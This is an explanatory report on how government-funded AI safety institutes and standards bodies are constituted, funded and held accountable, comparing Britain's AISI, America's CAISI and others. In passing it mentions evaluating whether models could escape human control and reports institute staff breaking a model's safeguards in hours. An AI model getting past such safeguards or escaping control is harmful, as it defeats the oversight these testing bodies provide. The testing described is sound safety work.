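# Independence and accountability of government-funded AI safety and standards bodies

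## What are these bodies, and what would make one independent and accountable?

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that studies and tests advanced AI models, usually without power to regulate the companies that build them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and within a year seven jurisdictions had some version of one, according to *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024). Governments also fund or rely on standards bodies, which write technical documents on how developers should test, document and manage AI systems. Most of the institutes are publicly funded parts of government and can usually test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, though many of these organisations, including standards bodies, present themselves as independent. Most of the vocabulary for judging them comes from political scientists, who have studied the independence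 and accountability of regulators and central banks for decades.

### How the institutes arose

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 prompted the political interest. In April 2023 the British prime minister and technology secretary announced a Frontier AI Taskforce ("frontier" meaning the most capable models at the time), which received an initial £100 million and recruited a research team inside government. Until then, as Mohanty and Bharadwaj recount in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), companies had only briefed officials on the risks of their own models. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the participating companies committed to independent testing.

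In the same month, ministers made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute. Its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gives its mission as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The United States put its institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, and Japan set up its own in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a report by the think tank IAPS, groups these three as technical government institutions with a mandate for advanced AI safety and no regulatory powers. Singapore gave the job to an existing university centre. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to form an international network. The British body was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, and the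 American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

They mainly run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. The British plan listed four areas to evaluate: how a model could help someone plan a cyberattack or a biological weapon; effects on society, such as manipulation and bias; how well safeguards withstand attack; and abilities that might let a model escape human control. The institute would also do basic research and pass information between companies, officials, academics and foreign partners.

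None of this makes an institute a regulator. The UK government wrote that its institute would not label any system "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions, so a company that dislikes a finding can release the model anyway. The EU's AI Office does similar technical work but is the exception in the international network. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that the office can also request information from model providers and impose sanctions under the EU's AI Act.

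The line between institutes and standards bodies is less clear. A standards body writes general rules for a whole class of products, and some European standards carry legal weight because a company that follows them is presumed to comply with EU law. An institute mostly reports on particular models. But IAPS lists research, standards and cooperation as the institutes' three core functions, and some critics have complained that the new institutes duplicate the older standards organisations.

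### Independent of whom?

The British founding paper promised evaluations "independent of commercial pressures". This is one of at least three kinds of independence that matter here, and a body can have one kind without the others.

A body's independence from ministers depends on who appoints and dismisses its head, who sets its budget, and who can hold back its findings. The British government offered its institute funding for the rest of the decade, on condition that the institute keep demonstrating the need for it. That is generous by the standards of public research, but the government still decides every year whether the funding continues.

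Independence from the companies is harder to secure because only they can give the institute access to their systems. The UK government conceded that the research and evaluations would depend on this access, and it planned to bring in expertise through secondments from the companies. The depth of access also matters. Testers with "black-box" access send a model questions and read its answers, roughly as a customer does, while "white-box" access lets them inspect its internals. They may also see the model before or after the company has tuned it to refuse dangerous requests. An institute that pushes a company too hard risks getting shallower access. Iyer describes a fear of regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees, but notes that the institutes could not test the models at all without good relations with the companies.

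An institute can also depend on other governments. Britain and the United States agreed early on to run joint tests, exchange staff and share information about risks. *AI Safety Institutes* lists obstacles to such sharing: findings are often commercially sensitive or bear on national security, legal mandates differ, and some countries lack the staff to assess the newest models. An institute without such staff has to take another state's results largely on trust, so it would depend on a foreign government for what it knows even if its own minister left it entirely alone.

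### Independence on paper and in practice

Formal independence is the protection that a body's statute or founding rules give it. De facto independence is how freely the body acts from day to day. Researchers have studied European regulators to test whether formal independence produces de facto independence.

Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, used his own index to score how independent agencies were by law in 17 countries and seven sectors. The index covers how long the agency's head serves, who can dismiss her, whether politicians can overturn the agency's decisions, where its money comes from, whether it controls its own staffing, and which regulatory powers it holds. Scores run from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more independence. The median regulator scored below 0.3 in Germany and Austria and above 0.6 in Ireland and Italy. Energy, telecoms and finance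 regulators scored higher than those for food safety or the environment. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, acknowledge that the scoring is somewhat arbitrary.

Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, then compared the formal scores with independence in practice. He measured the latter by factors such as how often people moved between the agency and politics or the industry, how often the agency was in contact with either, how partisan the appointments were, and who influenced the budget. Using fuzzy-set analysis, which tests whether a condition is necessary or sufficient for an outcome, he found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Gilardi and Maggetti plot 16 regulators by their formal score and their actual independence from politicians. The line slopes slightly upward,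 but the slope (0.37) is smaller than its standard error (0.43), and the formal score accounts for about 5% of the variation. Germany's finance regulator, BaFin, was more independent in practice than on paper, while Sweden's was less independent in practice.

In *Shall the law set them free?*, Hanretty and Koop (2012) studied a larger sample than these sixteen cases, with 87 agencies and 321 chief executives, again from 17 Western European countries and seven sectors. Nobody can observe political interference directly on that scale, so they used two proxies: how often agencies replaced their chief executives, and what share of changes of government were followed by a new chief executive within six months. The raw correlation between formal and actual independence was almost zero (0.03). Once they controlled for other differences between countries, they found a statistically significant but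 modest relationship. Raising formal independence by one standard deviation raised actual independence by about 0.2, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.82. A one-standard-deviation increase in the rule of law, roughly the gap between Spain and the United Kingdom, had a much larger effect. They calculate that to match the actual independence of Germany's BaFin, the Greek financial regulator would need one of the strongest statutes in the sample, and Greece would need to be as law-abiding as Norway.

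The two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. Both find that an agency's statute reveals little about how it behaves, and the larger one adds that the statute still helps somewhat, other things being equal. The statute is also the part that a legislature can change. The turnover measure has a weakness, since an obedient chief executive may last for decades. Hanretty and Koop checked the 26 chief executives who had served at least 12 years and found no sign that they owed their long tenure to subservience. Their measure does not cover independence from the regulated firms.

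These results probably apply only partly to AI safety institutes, because the agencies in both studies had legal powers over firms and stood outside the ministerial hierarchy.

That research did not cover units inside ministries, so the modest effect it found from adding protection to an existing statute is weak evidence about the effect of having a statute at all. Maggetti's work links de facto independence to older agencies, which would be a disadvantage for bodies founded in 2023, but Hanretty and Koop found no significant effect of age.

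Gilardi and Maggetti also suggest that an agency that depends heavily on politicians is likely to be fairly independent of the firms it regulates, because it cannot serve both. That reasoning suits an agency with its own powers, but an institute that needs a ministry for its budget and companies for its access could well depend on both.

Governments can also take back the independence they grant. *National de-delegation in multi-level settings* (Rangoni, 2022) finds that EU legislation and the threat of EU legal action have significantly restrained governments that might have reclaimed powers from their regulators. Such reversals were rare in Britain even without that pressure.

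Independence also doesn't guarantee good work. Britain's Financial Services Authority was independent on paper and in practice, with more than 2,500 staff and substantial powers, but it still took public blame for failing to prevent the 2008 financial crisis. Someone has to be able to ask such a body what it did and why.

### What accountability requires

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. Here the actor is the institute or its director, and the forum may be a minister, a parliamentary committee, an auditor, a court or a professional body. This definition is narrower than the everyday one, in which "accountable" is often a compliment meaning open, fair or well run, and an observer can check whether it applies.

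The actor is obliged, by law or custom, to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which takes more than issuing a press release. The forum can question the actor and challenge its answers. It passes judgement, for example by approving the accounts or condemning a decision. The actor may then face consequences, which can be penalties or rewards. They can be formal, such as a fine or dismissal, or informal, such as a ruined reputation.

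Some scholars would call reporting and debate enough without that last step. Bovens insists that consequences be possible, because otherwise an actor is merely volunteering information. He does not require that a penalty ever follow, or that the forum impose it alone. An ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against public bodies, often cannot enforce anything but can report to a parliament, which can press a minister to put pressure on the agency.

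Several practices adopted in the name of accountability do not meet this definition. Publishing test results is transparency, which may give a forum the information it needs but doesn't oblige anyone to answer questions about it. Consulting companies and campaigners on a draft is participation, which happens before a decision, whereas an account is given afterwards. A ministerial order is a form of control. The British founding paper refers to "publicly accountable evaluations" but sets out no procedure for the public, or Parliament on its behalf, to question the evaluators.

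ICANN, the private corporation that administers the internet's address system, drew criticism for a similar gap. Mueller (2009), in *ICANN Inc*, observes that ICANN responded to complaints about its accountability by creating more opportunities for public comment. Private corporations ordinarily answer to members or shareholders, to customers who can go elsewhere, or to courts and regulators, but *ICANN Inc* argues that none of these checks applied. An AI safety institute also has no shareholders, and citizens can't switch to a competitor, so its accountability depends mostly on public supervision.

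### Why independence and accountability can conflict

Anyone who can impose consequences on a body can use that power to influence it. A minister who can dismiss a director for wasting money can also dismiss her for an unwelcome finding about a company that the government is courting. A fixed term protects her from being dismissed for the finding, but it also makes it harder to dismiss her for wasting money.

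The conflict also appears in how scholars measure independence. In Hanretty and Koop's version of the index, an agency counts as more independent if it has no formal duty to report to the executive. They dropped a separate item about reporting to the legislature, because it had no relation to independence or its answers did not line up in the expected order. This is weak evidence that answering to a parliament limits an agency's freedom less than answering to a minister does. It also matters what an agency has to account for. A committee can ask how an institute spent its money, whom it hired and why it delayed a report, without telling it what to find.

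Answering to more forums does not necessarily make a body more accountable. In *Pathologies of Accountability*, Koppell (2005) distinguishes five meanings of accountability: transparency, liability, controllability, responsibility and responsiveness. He argues that an organisation becomes less effective when it faces conflicting expectations based on different meanings, a condition he calls "multiple accountabilities disorder". The case he studies is ICANN in its first four years, and one organisation cannot show how common the disorder is. But an institute could plausibly face the same problem, since a director who partly meets each of several conflicting demands may satisfy no one. Outside scientists might want the full test data, while the company wants its secrets kept, as the access agreement promised. The minister might want the institute to follow government priorities, while a parliamentary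 committee wants to know whether the minister interfered.

### Three tests for an accountability mechanism

Bovens's steps suggest three questions for judging a hearing, an audit or a request for documents. Did the forum learn something it would not otherwise have known? Did it get an explanation? Did anything change? Bovens's definition requires only that consequences be possible. The third question is stricter because a mechanism can have every formal power and never affect anything.

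A hypothetical case shows how the tests work. A national institute evaluates a company's new model and finds that it can plan a break-in to a hospital's computer network. The company releases the model ten days later. A month after the release, the institute publishes a report with one vague sentence about cyber risks, and a parliamentary committee calls the institute's director to a hearing.

The director spends the first hour repeating the published report, so the committee learns nothing new until a member asks for dates. She then discloses two facts that were not public: the institute warned the company nine days before the release, and the access agreement lets the company strike details from any public report.

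The member asks why the institute signed such a clause. If the director replies that the agreement is confidential, the committee still has no explanation. If she says that the company refused access without the clause, and that the minister approved it because otherwise there would have been no test, the committee has a reason it can dispute. It also learns that the institute gave up some of its independence to the company, with the minister's consent.

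The hearing produces information and an explanation, and the committee recommends that companies be able to delay details for at most 30 days. The government promises to keep the matter under review, but the next agreement contains the same clause.

If the next agreement had included the 30-day limit, that alone would not have proved that the committee caused the change. The institute might already have been renegotiating, and only drafts or later testimony would settle that. It is also possible to miss an effect of accountability, because, as Bovens points out, actors often adjust their conduct when they expect a forum to judge it badly. A director who refuses a bad clause because she expects to have to defend it at a hearing has responded to accountability, even though no hearing takes place and no committee records the change.

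## What is each body in law, and how does it present itself?

A committee that wants to question an institute first has to find out who is responsible for it, which is often unclear from the institute's name. The AI Security Institute is part of the British government, while the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, is a charity with its own trustees. China's nearest equivalent is an association of existing institutions.

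The state runs or largely funds many of these bodies, but they act as independent institutes, associations or charities when they hire people, meet foreign counterparts or deal with companies. A body's legal form determines who appoints its head, who can close it and who can stop it from publishing. How it describes itself mostly affects who is willing to work for it or with it.

### Government units with an institute's name

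The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes itself on its website as "a mission-driven research organisation" and says that its founders designed it "like a startup in the government". It has no legal existence of its own. No act of Parliament created it, its contracts are the government's contracts, and until July 2026 it was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The prime minister then broke up DSIT and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, as set out in the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, and he could presumably close AISI just as easily.

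AISI's website still named DSIT as its parent department after DSIT had ceased to exist. In October the front page called AISI a directorate of DSIT, and the footer of a page published on 30 November described it as a research organisation within that department. This looks like neglect rather than an attempt to mislead, but a member of the public looking for the right minister to write to would have found the wrong department.

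The government also chooses AISI's leaders. The 2023 founding paper named the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair and announced a process for appointing a chief executive. By 2026 an interim director, Adam Beaumont, was running the institute. He had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and returned there in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). His successor, Henry de Zoete, had advised the government on technology for years and helped set up the institute.

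De Zoete's career has been closer to politics than to laboratory science. Trendall (2026), in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, reports that he was a special adviser (a political appointee) to the Conservative education secretary Michael Gove, and later the digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign for Britain to leave the EU. In March 2026 a Labour government gave him a part-time civil-service post as an adviser on AI and investment. Maggetti, studying regulators, counted movement between an agency and politics as a sign of weak independence, and AISI would score badly on that item. But de Zoete has now worked for governments of both main parties, so it is hard to call his appointment partisan.

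The roles overlap more clearly in the case of Jade Leung, who for a time led the technical side of testing AI models while also helping the government to attract AI investment. Until the end of September 2026 she was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that she would give up both full-time jobs and become vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, a new unit whose job includes spreading the use of AI across the public sector. In the same announcement, the AI minister thanked her for building AISI and for establishing "AI Growth Zones", areas that the government has set aside for data centres.

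That overlap existed in the civil service too. Before the move to the Cabinet Office, Oliver Ilott, a founding director of AISI, was the DSIT official responsible for both AISI and "AI opportunities", according to the UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. Nothing suggests that he or Leung softened a finding. But an official in that position has to weigh a damaging test result against a policy of encouraging investment, and the public cannot see how he does it.

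The UK government wrote in AISI's founding paper that the institute would share its findings "appropriately" with policymakers, companies, foreign partners and the public, but did not say who would decide what was appropriate. Because AISI is part of the government, a minister could withhold a report without overriding any written protection.

A letter from November 2026 shows how the two identities work together. De Zoete and AISI's chief strategy officer, Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. AISI posted the text on its blog as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), and Burnham's office released it on the government's website the same day. De Zoete and Burnikell worked for the government Burnham led, although one would expect a published letter to a head of government to come from an academy of sciences or a campaign group.

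CAISI, the American counterpart, is further down the hierarchy, within NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. In the department's 2025 *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the secretary announced that he would turn the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI "under the direction of President Trump". Congress had not written the body's duties into law, so there was no statute to change. In autumn 2026 the body took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president ordered federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence", as described in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*.

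CAISI claims less independence than AISI does. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as "industry's primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and joint research. An Associated Press report of 8 November 2026, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), does call it "an independent division of the Commerce Department", but the report is about its staff being asked to answer informally to a White House office.

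CAISI's leaders have had no protection from dismissal. In April 2026 the government chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, to run CAISI, and he held the job for four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed him, partly because the administration was hostile to Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. A Commerce Department official told The Daily Signal that the department had decided to move in a different direction (*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). The accounts differ on who made the decision, but neither mentions any fault in Burns's work.

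The department replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported Fall's resignation three months later. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting director of CAISI while keeping his main job, according to ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026). The Senate had confirmed Raman as head of NIST in May, before he was asked to run CAISI. In November CAISI still had no permanent head.

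Hanretty and Koop used turnover of chief executives as a sign of political interference. Having three heads between April and July would be an extreme result by that measure. But the measure suits large samples better than single cases, and there is no evidence that anyone forced Fall out.

CAISI's superiors in government decide whether it can publish its findings. Transformer reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Two people familiar with the center told Transformer that testing and research continued. By November CAISI had still not resumed publication.

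Japan's institute has slightly more distance from ministers. Its host is the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which has its own legal personality and management, although the economy ministry oversees it. Australia, like Britain, put its institute inside a government department.

The European AI Office has the clearest legal status. The EU's AI Act defines it as a function of the European Commission, and it sits inside the directorate-general for digital policy. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 survey by a European think tank, argues that the office is not really a safety institute, because the Commission first designed it to apply the AI Act and added the work of an institute later. The office is also more open about what it is than most of the others, since it carries the Commission's name and companies know they are dealing with the Commission.

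### Research centres with a national role

In 2024 Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre, which had existed at Nanyang Technological University since 2022, as its AI safety institute. The university is a company with its own governing board, and it employs the academics who run the centre. The state gives the centre its money and national role, mainly through the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency that both regulates and promotes the telecoms and media industries.

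Closing such a centre and ending its national role are therefore separate decisions. The government could give the title of safety institute to another body, and the university could continue the research if it found the money. A head who fell out with ministers might lose the role but keep a professorship, which a civil servant would not have to fall back on. But a minister can tell Parliament that the research is the university's business, and the university can say that the government sets the priorities. CFG adds that the centre has a wider remit than most safety institutes and has to balance safety against encouraging innovation.

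South Korea placed its institute inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large government-funded laboratory. ETRI is legally separate from the science ministry, so the institute's staff work for a research organisation, not for a minister. But ETRI depends on the state for its budget and its place in the national research system, and the institute is only one unit of ETRI. Korea has gone further than Britain by providing for a safety institute in legislation. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister run one.

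The Canadian institute belongs to the federal innovation department and splits its research between two routes. Academics propose and carry out part of it through CIFAR, a registered charity that has funded academic research for decades. The National Research Council, a federal agency, carries out other projects according to the government's priorities. The two routes probably give researchers different degrees of freedom. An academic with a CIFAR grant can publish an awkward result as a university employee, under the norms of academic freedom, while a scientist at the National Research Council is a public servant working on a project that the government requested.

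This arrangement also makes it harder to say who is accountable for what. If a CIFAR project wasted its money, the charity's board would be responsible for the grant and the minister for deciding to use the charity. A parliamentary committee could question the minister about the contract but would have less standing to ask about the science.

The French and Indian institutes are networks. CFG lists a French evaluation centre run by Inria (a public institute for computing research) and LNE (a national measurement and testing laboratory). In 2025 the French government brought these two and other public bodies together as a national institute for evaluating and securing AI, without creating a new legal entity. India's institute consists of universities and other organisations, which the government coordinates through its national AI programme. In both countries the "institute" is an agreement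 among bodies that already had their own heads, budgets and overseers.

### Associations and foundations tied to a state

Around the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China presented the China AI Safety and Development Association, a group of existing institutions that acts as the country's counterpart to foreign safety institutes. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. News reports often list China among the countries with a safety institute, as the Indian Express does without further comment in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a profile of AISI.

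The association's form differs from AISI's in almost every respect. It has mainly represented China in discussions abroad, while its members do the research and testing under their own names. Each member has its own head and reports to the state separately, a public university to the education authorities and the Academy to the industry ministry. The association can't readily order a member to test a model or publish a result.

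The word "association" also doesn't imply the distance from government that it would in Britain. Chinese associations generally need a government body's approval to register, and they remain under official supervision. When members of the association meet a foreign institute, they can talk as scientists, and their hosts may learn things that a diplomat would not tell them. But the hosts can't tell from the association's name whether a view is the speaker's own, her university's or the government's. A Chinese scientist who meets someone from AISI has the same problem, because that person is an official of the British state.

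Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wholly owns the AI Verify Foundation, which presents itself as a not-for-profit foundation with a worldwide community of members. The foundation develops AI Verify, a set of open-source tools for testing AI systems, and brings together companies that use or build such tools.

As the sole owner, IMDA ultimately decides who runs the foundation and whether it continues. Premier members, which included Google, IBM and Microsoft when the foundation started in 2023, help to set its direction. The foundation therefore looks more independent of government and industry than it is. This is less worrying because its testing tools are public and anyone can inspect the code, so they require less trust than a confidential report on a single model.

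The connections between Singapore's organisations are also confusing. IMDA owns the foundation and helped to fund the Digital Trust Centre. CFG's table of parent bodies lists IMDA and the foundation for the centre, but not the university where the centre is based. An outsider with a complaint about a Singaporean test would have to choose between at least three organisations.

### A charity that depends on state money

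The Alan Turing Institute has the strongest formal claim to independence of all these bodies, yet a minister still changed its direction. Five universities and a public research council founded it in 2015. It is a company and a registered charity, and its trustees appoint the chief executive and approve its strategy. Under English charity law, trustees may accept conditional public money, but they must judge for themselves whether doing so serves the charity's purposes and may not simply carry out a minister's wishes.

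In July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to the institute's chair. He wanted defence and national security to become the core of its work, suggested that its leaders should have a suitable background, and indicated that the government could review its longer-term funding. He had no power to dismiss the chief executive, but the institute depended on a large government grant, so the trustees could hardly ignore the letter.

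A few days later a member of Parliament asked the government how the remits of AISI and the Turing differed. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (2025) reproduces the reply from Feryal Clark, a junior minister. She wrote that the secretary of state had proposed a shift in the Turing's remit "towards national security, defence, and sovereignty". In the next sentence she described the Turing as "an independent organisation" that was handling the change internally.

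Both statements were accurate. The government had asked for the change, and the institute would answer for it. A member who wanted to know which research projects would end, or how many people would lose their jobs, had to ask the trustees, who do not answer to Parliament. If the trustees had told their staff that they had no real choice, the staff could not have appealed to a minister.

In August 2025 a group of staff complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, about the institute's governance and leadership. They warned that a loss of government funding could cause the institute to collapse. The chief executive, Jean Innes, announced in September that she would step down.

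It was sensible to complain to the commission, the only forum with authority over the trustees. The commission can examine whether trustees have managed an institution properly and can give them advice or orders. It has no jurisdiction over the minister, who had the most influence over the outcome, so it can't decide whether the minister should have linked the funding to a new remit.

There is a case for what Kyle did, because the state was the Turing's main funder and a government that pays for a national institute may reasonably want a say in what it works on. Research councils routinely set priorities. The hint about leadership is harder to defend, because choosing the chief executive was the trustees' job. If the government wants to make such choices, it could take over the institute openly and answer for it in Parliament.

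### What a dual identity makes possible

The most obvious advantage for a government body of presenting itself as a startup is in hiring. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that the government struggles to recruit people who can test AI models because companies pay them more. He suggested bringing them in for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A researcher who would never apply to a ministry may well join a government body that calls itself a startup and has well-known scientists on its staff.

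CFG reports that AISI's forerunner published its first progress report 81 days after the government announced its leadership, and by then had recruited researchers with a combined 50 years of experience at leading AI laboratories. It also reports that the American institute hired Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, within 74 days, while the European AI Office had neither a head of its safety unit nor a chief scientist after more than 104 days.

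This comparison gives only limited support to the startup model. The American institute was inside NIST, an old federal agency, yet recruited as fast as the British one. The European office had a law to prepare for and a wider range of duties. Money and a prime minister's personal interest may explain more of Britain's speed than organisational style does. Still, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, which announces the hiring of one of AISI's strategists, says AISI grew from dozens to hundreds of staff in two years while "carrying the accountabilities of government".

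Being called an institute also helps in diplomacy. In July 2025 the international network of institutes elected Ilott, then AISI's director, as its chair, according to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair*. The members met alongside a machine-learning conference in Vancouver, where technical talk is easier than at a meeting of ministers. The next month Ilott took over the DSIT post that covered AI opportunities. The members had elected the head of a research institute, but he was also a senior British civil servant whose government could reassign him at any time.

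Companies may also find it easier to trust a research body. AISI says its work with AI companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches". Some of those companies told CFG they had chosen to work with AISI because it did the best work. An engineer can explain a model's weakness to another engineer without worrying about admitting it to a regulator. The same trust might exist if AISI called itself a directorate, since it would have the same staff and they would still have no power to punish anyone.

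### What it costs

The drawback is that each forum can treat the body as someone else's responsibility. Clark's answer about the Turing and CAISI's position in late 2026 are both examples. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing the news site The Information, reported in October that three senior officials from the center would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, according to the same article, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center.

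Formally, CAISI still answered through NIST to Commerce Secretary Lutnick. If a committee asked him why CAISI had stopped publishing, he could refer it to the White House, which could reply that CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department. When the Associated Press asked the White House specific questions about CAISI, it received a general statement about the president's plans for AI.

In support of the new arrangement, a White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to where decisions were made. Transformer's account of an earlier episode supports this. CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's most advanced models days before the administration restricted them, but its results seem to have had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a contest among the president's advisers. Some observers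 also told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the center more money.

An institute's independence is only useful if people in power listen to it, but it can be close to the president without operating informally. The administration could have published an order naming the person in charge and stating who approves reports, and a committee would then have known whom to call.

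### Can a state-funded body be honest about what it finds?

AISI's record is the best evidence that a unit inside government can report unwelcome facts, at least about companies. The Indian Express reports that its staff found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The staff broke through the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, AISI published its own findings within six days.

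Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, told the paper that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework" and that the job belongs to democratic institutions. State funding removes one motive for leniency, since AISI's salaries don't depend on whether a model sells. Older agencies show that the approach can last. The Associated Press compares CAISI with the American road-safety agency, which also belongs to a government department and which crash-tests cars and publishes the data. Because that agency publishes results routinely, a minister who wanted to suppress one would have to visibly break with its usual practice.

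AISI's findings so far mostly concern the products of American companies and cause British ministers little trouble. A harder test would be a finding that embarrassed the government, for instance about a system it had just bought for the health service. CAISI's best-known report, mentioned in MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, compared the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models with leading American ones and considered the implications for national security. Its subject suited the administration's rivalry with China. The report may be entirely sound, but its publication is little evidence of how the administration would treat an unflattering report on an American model.

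Honest staff can therefore produce honest tests inside a ministry, and AISI's staff probably do. But they can't guarantee that the public will see the results, because under the present legal forms someone else decides whether to release them.

| Body | How it presents itself | What it is in law | Who has the final say over its leadership or future |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | A research organisation, "like a startup in the government" | Part of the Cabinet Office; part of DSIT until July 2026 | The prime minister and other ministers |
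| CAISI (US), now CAISSI | Industry's main point of contact for testing | A unit of NIST, within the Commerce Department | The commerce secretary and the White House |
| Japan's institute | A national AI safety institute | A unit hosted by a public agency | The agency and the ministries that oversee it |
| European AI Office | The EU's centre of AI expertise | A function of the European Commission | The Commission, within the limits of the AI Act |
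| Singapore's institute | A national institute at a university | A research centre of Nanyang Technological University | The university for the centre; the government for the national role |
| South Korea's institute | A national research institute | A unit of ETRI, a state-funded laboratory | ETRI and the science ministry |
| The Canadian institute | A national institute that works with academics | Part of a federal department, with some research run through a charity | The federal government; CIFAR's board for the charity |
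| China AI Safety and Development Association | China's counterpart to foreign institutes | An association of existing institutions, many of them public | Its members and the Chinese authorities |
| AI Verify Foundation (Singapore) | A not-for-profit foundation with a worldwide community | A subsidiary wholly owned by IMDA | IMDA |
| Alan Turing Institute (UK) | The national institute for data science and AI | A company and registered charity | Its trustees, subject to pressure from its main funder |

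## What do these bodies disclose about their money and governance?

An outsider who suspects that a minister or a company has influenced an institute's findings needs documents to test the suspicion. Full disclosure would cover six things:

- where the institute's money comes from and how much it receives, including help in kind such as free computing
- its contracts and grants, with names and amounts
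- the members of its boards and advisory panels
- a register of interests, which lists the shares, jobs and other ties that could bias its leaders and advisers
- the text of its agreements with AI companies
- the rules on who may delay or stop a publication

A list of funders shows who could hurt the institute by withdrawing support. A register of interests would show, for example, whether an evaluator owns shares in the company whose model she is testing. Publication rules matter because even a well-funded institute with no conflicts of interest may need somebody's permission to report a dangerous result.

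### How much money AISI receives

Newspapers have given AISI's funding as £100 million, £240 million, £360 million and about £66 million a year. Most of these figures are correct but cover different periods. Ministers announced the initial £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became AISI. DSIT, AISI's parent department at the time, allocated it £66 million for the financial year from April 2025 to March 2026 (DSIT, 2025).

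The £240 million was part of a £2 billion plan for AI in the government's multi-year spending review of June 2025, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That October, DSIT (2025) allocated £60 million a year in its research plans for the four years from April 2026 to March 2030. In a footnote, DSIT describes this as enough "to maintain current operations", although it is 9% less than the £66 million of the year before, even before adjusting for inflation.

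A Bloomberg column in Mint in September 2026 credited the AI Security Institute (AISI) with £240 million "in 2025" and an annual budget of about £66 million. But the £240 million is the annual budget added up over four years, none of which is 2025/26. AISI's website did not clear this up, as it was still advertising £66 million per financial year in June 2026.

The £360 million figure is harder to explain. The Indian Express gave it in spring 2026 as the total government money behind AISI, without a breakdown. The initial £100 million, the £66 million and the £240 million add up to £406 million. The total would be £360 million if AISI had received only £54 million before April 2025. That is possible, because a minister announced the initial £100 million but the institute may not have received all of it. Checking this would require spending figures for those first two years.

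The newspaper printed its £360 million figure months before the government promised AISI a further £120 million in October 2026, so the figure did not come from adding that sum to the £240 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the £120 million, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) confirms that the chancellor included it in his Budget. The Treasury did not say how many years the £120 million covers, although in the same announcement it gave a period of three years for the £23 million it promised an institute studying the economics of AI. Spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the £120 million would raise AISI's budget from £60 million to £100 million a year.

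### Why AISI has no accounts of its own

AISI publishes no accounts because it legally has no money of its own. Parliament grants money to departments, and each department's most senior civil servant answers to Parliament for how it is spent. AISI's spending up to March 2026 is therefore somewhere in the annual report and accounts that DSIT (2026) presented to the House of Commons in July.

AISI's allocation was less than 0.5 per cent of the £15.5 billion DSIT spent that year. The spending tables in the report's performance section have rows for the Met Office and the Geospatial Commission, among others, but none for AISI. The budget that Parliament approved in advance is no more specific. DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26*, a memorandum explaining the budget to MPs, puts AI in a single budget line of about £347 million with broadband, the communications regulator Ofcom and the data-protection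 regulator. In principle, ministers could move half of AISI's money to broadband without changing that total.

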